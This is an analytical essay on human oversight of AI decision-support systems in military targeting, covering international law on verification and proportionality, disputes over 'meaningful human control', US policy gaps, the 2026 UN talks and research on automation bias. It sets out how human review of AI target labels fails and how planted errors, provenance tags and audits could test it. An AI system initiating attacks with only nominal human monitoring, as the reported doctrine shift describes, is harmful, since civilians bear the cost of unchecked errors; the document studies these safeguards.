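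The ICRC thinks a commander is unlikely to meet her legal obligations if she relies on a single system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target. For the barn vehicle, she would need something besides "rocket launcher, 0.81". What counts as a single output is less clear when software has already merged a photograph, a radar report and an intercepted call into one label. She cannot tell whether the three sources agree unless she can see them separately.

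The law also sets no percentage at which a target counts as verified. But if there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a school, the treaty requires attackers to presume that it is civilian. A high score based on an old record does not remove that doubt.

### Why a number cannot settle proportionality

Under the proportionality rule, a commander compares the civilian harm and the military advantage she expects from an attack. Suppose software estimates that an attack on the barn vehicle will kill three civilians. If the vehicle is a launcher about to fire on a town, she might reasonably accept that harm. If its crew abandoned it a month ago, the attack would gain almost nothing and the same three deaths would be excessive.

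A programmer could write a formula that weighs civilian lives against military advantage, but it would need a set value for how much advantage justifies each death. The law assigns that judgement to the commander, so the formula would only move it to a programmer who knows nothing about the town.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce this judgement to arithmetic. She sees them as part of an older trend that includes the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a limit on the civilian deaths expected from an attack. Staff can easily come to treat an attack below the limit as lawful, although the limit takes no account of what the attack would achieve. Dorsey accepts that such tools can help to protect civilians. An estimate of three deaths is useful to a commander who would otherwise have guessed none, provided the commander still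 asks what the attack is for.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) write in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems may limit or even exclude people's involvement in legally significant decisions, because they help identify, select and nominate targets.

### "Meaningful control" and "appropriate levels of judgement"

Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. For Human Rights Watch, this includes keeping speed and scale within what users can mentally handle. The United States prefers the wording of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires designers to build weapons that let users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

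In a paper for the 2018 UN talks, the US government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This is reasonable, since a ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone can examine each missile, while a planned attack on a building can wait. But as Human Rights Watch (2023) objected, neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 replacement explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

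"Meaningful" is also vague, but it describes a result. An officer who approves every nomination in 20 seconds is clearly not exercising meaningful control, but she might be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgement if her superiors consider speed more important. In practice, the choice of adjective matters less than whether anyone specifies what the officer must be able to do.

Diplomats have tried to combine the two phrases. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and others supported "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Austria and Belgium would have preferred to include "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the combined term.

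### The US directive does not cover decision support

Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive therefore does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It would cover the classifier in the barn example if the classifier steered a missile, but not if it sent the same label to an analyst.

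The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The department had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

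Analysts disagree about what the update should contain. CSIS wants the department to treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system, which would close much of the gap. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add rules for decision support, including requirements for a named person accountable for each engagement, human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and logs that auditors can read.

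US targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers the revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

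Congress may itself define the US phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved a bill that would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without such judgement. This would extend the rule to decision support, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe what that judgement would look like. The requirements that Arms Control Today lists apply to the machine, so a system could meet them all even if its operator had 20 seconds per target.

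### The UN talks in 2026

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members generally decide by consensus. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so any resulting treaty might not cover most decision-support systems.

In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly repeated their call for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons and warned that the risks had grown, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). The expert group finished its report in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. By then 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority.

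IANS, relaying The Washington Post, writes that US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the report on the final day. They removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, which was the provision most relevant to decision support. The final text also drops references to explainability and traceability.

In November, the convention's 128 member countries failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. Other UN discussions cover military AI more broadly, including decision support, but those held in Geneva in June 2026 were informal exchanges. There, Human Rights Watch asked governments for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

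### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Amnesty International, quoted in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, says China and India also prefer existing law or national guidelines.

Good arguments support this view. The duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm apply whatever tools an army uses, and a commander cannot transfer them to a program. NSPM-11 likewise states that commanders remain responsible and accountable. New rules written for today's software could soon be out of date, and states that ignore the present law might ignore a new treaty too.

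These duties are hard to enforce when a machine's mistake is passed along by many people. Under command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable if she knew, or had reason to know, that her subordinates were committing war crimes and she failed to prevent or punish them. If an analyst honestly believes a wrong label, there may be no war crime for which her commander could be responsible. If the database has also dropped the label's score and source, investigators may be unable to show that anyone had reason to doubt the label.

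The law can therefore state people's duties adequately and still fail to change what they do. Most of the missing detail belongs in military procedures, which an army can write without a treaty. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, finds three different policy wordings among Australia's partners, all based on the same law. It offers five draft procedures for units to develop before formal doctrine is updated.

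### Conditions that an inspector could check

Human Rights Watch says judgement requires training, information, time and procedures. The ICRC asks for time to deliberate, a way to check the machine's output against another source, and the practical ability to disregard it. These requirements can be turned into questions that an inspector could answer from records and tests.

| Condition | What an inspector could examine | Warning sign |
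|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes available per nomination, compared with how long a competent check takes | Reviewers approve files faster than they could read them |
| Independent information | Whether the reviewer opened a source outside the software's own record | All the evidence traces back to one database entry |
| Competence | The share of planted errors she catches and of sound nominations she wrongly rejects | Nobody has measured either |
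| Authority to refuse | Whether she can stop a nomination herself, and what happens to her if she does | A refusal needs a superior's signature but an approval does not |
| Record of refusals | The number of refusals, the reasons and what later proved true | The log contains only approved targets |

An army needs all five. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, but they had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The air-defence adviser on USS Vincennes had the aircraft's altitude on his own console but did not look at it.

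A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between about 56 and 94 per cent. A headquarters would therefore need many more planted errors to compare the competence of individual reviewers, though it could judge a whole team sooner by pooling the results.

No published trial has established a minimum review time for target nominations or tested whether recording refusals makes officers more willing to refuse. The conditions follow from the law and the known ways checks fail. The evidence on particular remedies comes mostly from studies of students, pilots, medical staff and online workers.

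### Making people answer for accuracy

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used their flight simulation to test whether people rely less on a faulty aid if they expect to have to justify their performance. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those held accountable for their response time or the joystick task showed no comparable benefit.

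A headquarters that counts targets per day holds its officers accountable for speed, which gives them no extra reason to catch a wrong label.

Imposing accountability on professionals does not always improve their performance. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots they would have to answer for their performance, but found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

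Paying reviewers for performance may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task, and performance pay had no consistent effect. When participants also had to correct every error they reported, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. An officer who has to write a page to reject a target, but only click to approve it, has the same incentive to accept the machine's suggestion.

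### Adding a second reviewer

A second person watching the same aid may catch almost no additional errors, as the student pairs in the earlier flight experiment showed. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found much the same with professional crews.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored an automated process either alone or believing that a partner was monitoring it too. Those who believed they had a partner checked less, and two of them together found no more failures than one person working alone.

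Second reviewers can still be useful, but these results show that they need different evidence or a different task. An analyst who receives the photograph without the label, and does not know whether anyone else has approved it, cannot rely on a colleague's approval. This review takes roughly as long as the first one, so it slows the decision.

### Practice with a failing aid

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. During training, half of them saw the aid give occasional wrong diagnoses, while the researchers told the other half only that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis.

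Yet the checks were still incomplete, and 5 of the 24 followed the aid when it finally gave a wrong diagnosis. The sample is too small to show whether the training reduced these errors of commission. There is therefore stronger evidence that practice with failures makes people check than that it helps them reach the right answer.

Trainers would also have to choose failures that resemble those in the field. An analyst who has practised spotting tankers labelled as launchers may learn to look at the image, but this practice will not teach her to check the age of the database entry. People check less after a long run of correct outputs, so the effect of the training probably fades without repetition. No published trial has followed intelligence staff for months to measure how quickly it fades.

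### Showing uncertainty

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested the effect of showing pilots how a decision aid's confidence changed. Thirty flight instructors flew a simulator in icing conditions with a fallible aid that diagnosed where ice was forming. Those who saw the aid's confidence rise and fall had significantly fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

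In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked online participants to predict people's incomes with help from an AI model. Showing the model's confidence helped participants trust it more when it was more reliable, but their final decisions were no more accurate. They knew little that the model didn't, so they could not do much better than it when it was unsure.

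A confidence score can direct attention to doubtful cases only if it is low when the machine is wrong. The US Air Force targeting program from 2021 was overconfident, so its scores would have directed attention away from its mistakes. An army should therefore test calibration in field conditions before it puts scores on a commander's screen. Scores take little time to read, but a low score can help a commander avoid an error only if she has a second source to consult.

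### Explanations

Many policies call for AI systems that explain their outputs. Among Israeli personnel, more detailed information removed the reluctance to approve strikes that a system had recommended. Explanations can therefore change decisions, but they may not make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Explaining a machine's recommendations often does not help people judge them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI aid about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from explanations or confidence scores.

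*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided, but not when the explanations were themselves hard to check.

In targeting, a highlighted outline of the supposed launch tubes might pass this test, because an analyst can see at once whether the tubes are there. A paragraph about the vehicle's "pattern of movement" would not pass if it took an hour to verify.

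*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a systematic review of 35 studies, found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. It also found that complex or misleading explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. The review recommends designs that make users verify the output themselves.

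### Judging before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants, who chose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce carbohydrates. One group decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received a suggestion and an explanation. However, they liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

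Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect of order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged defendants' guilt, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy less if they had recorded their own judgement first.

The method also has a drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, in which those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

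When the machine is usually right, making analysts less likely to agree with it in general is a poor way to catch errors, because it mostly stops correct labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If a new procedure makes analysts 10 percentage points less likely to accept any label, it stops 5 more wrong labels but also 95 more right ones. This could still be worthwhile if stopping a label means looking at another photograph, but it would be dangerous for a crew awaiting an incoming missile.

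Hiding the label may also not be enough in a targeting office. If analysts see only flagged images, they know that the classifier found something in each one. A supervisor could mix in unflagged images, which would also expose errors of omission. In the earlier district example, adding 670 randomly chosen unflagged objects would double the analysts' work and reveal only one or two of the 20 missed launchers, though it would help estimate how much the software misses.

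No published trial has tested any of these designs on officers who review real target nominations.

### Can a human check make matters worse?

Rules that require human review may do harm if that review is often weak. Ben Green (2022) makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on 41 policies, mainly for civilian government. He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies still give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human check makes them appear safe. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the person who missed the mistake rather than on those who chose the algorithm.

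The promise of a human check can make a classifier acceptable even if the check removes little of the danger. An army that would never let a classifier with a 10 per cent error rate choose targets alone might buy it because an analyst will check every label. If the analyst catches a fifth of the mistakes, 80 of every 1,000 labels are still wrong and unnoticed, compared with 100 without the check.

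Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show that it is appropriate at all and to give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. Green does not propose to take people out of the process.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that adding a person often fails to correct errors, but point out that people in such systems have other roles, such as accepting responsibility, slowing a process down or keeping it going when the machine breaks. A reviewer who catches few wrong labels may still be the only person who can halt an attack when a ceasefire begins. Removing her would make sense only if something else could perform those roles.

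Officers correctly dismissed the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, and military defenders of human review can also cite this example. But those officers could compare the warnings with direct sensor data, so the example supports Green's demand for evidence about the particular review arrangement.

His argument is convincing where officials offer a person's presence as the main proof of safety, as the Pentagon does when it says that a human is always in the loop. His remedy of public review is harder to apply to classified systems. Inspectors general and congressional committees could examine the evidence in private, but they would need figures on how many planted errors reviewers catch, and no armed force has published such figures.

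### Measures aimed at the chain

Even a well-trained reviewer with enough time cannot recover information that earlier steps have removed. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that time limits and similar safeguards are unlikely to be enough, because assumptions enter a system throughout its life. Greipl's example is software that identifies threats by the way people walk. If its training data omitted people with disabilities, it may label a civilian with an unusual gait as a threat, and an officer who shares the assumption will not notice the error.

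Keeping provenance would let software count sources instead of reports. If every entry carried an identifier for the original sensor reading, a commander's screen could show "three reports, one photograph". The identifier could show that two reports share a secret source without revealing what that source is. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), a laboratory study by Enke and Zimmermann, suggests that this could help. Many participants counted repeated information twice, but did so much less when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying independent signals. No published trial has tested such a display in a headquarters.

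An expiry date would limit how long staff can use a record without checking it. A mobile launcher's position might expire after a few hours and a building's function after a year. Software would then mark the entry "unverified" and keep it off strike lists until somebody attached a newer image. Without the image requirement, staff might renew the date without checking the record. If a database held 10,000 buildings and each annual check took ten minutes, the work would take about one full-time analyst, though difficult sites would take far longer to check.

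Expiry dates on targeting records would not have been enough at Minab, where staff reportedly reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting the database. An analyst who finds a change also needs the authority to suspend the entry immediately. There is no published trial of expiry dates.

Cross-checks work best when an error in one source would not affect the other. A business directory or school website can contradict a military database because different people compiled it. These checks should run before a nomination reaches the commander, so that the file includes any contradiction without anyone having to ask for it. The checks will produce false alarms, and an enemy could create a fake website to protect a real military site, so a contradiction should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection of the nomination.

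Medical researchers have tested on a large scale how to divide checks between people and machines. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the team randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two did. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with 44 per cent less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. The trial shows that an organisation can save human effort without losing accuracy by concentrating it on the riskier cases.

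An army could likewise send its riskiest target nominations to two analysts, but no comparable trial exists for targeting, and the army could not assume the same result. The Swedish radiologists could confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy, and no opponent was trying to fool the software.

Audits could show whether reviewers are doing more than forwarding files. A rejection rate near zero is a warning sign if the software has a known error rate, but a higher rate is weak evidence of careful review. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a skilled reviewer might reject 80 of the wrong ones and 20 sound ones. A colleague who rejected every tenth file without reading it would have the same 10 per cent rejection rate, but would stop about 10 wrong ones and 90 sound ones.

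Supervisors can tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors for them to catch. Airport security software already does something similar, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and recording whether the screener notices them. In a targeting office, supervisors would have to ensure that a planted nomination could never reach a weapon, a serious concern given the NORAD test data of 1979. They would also have to keep officers from learning to recognise the fakes. Armed forces have published no trial of this method for target nominations, and no figures on how often their reviewers reject real ones.
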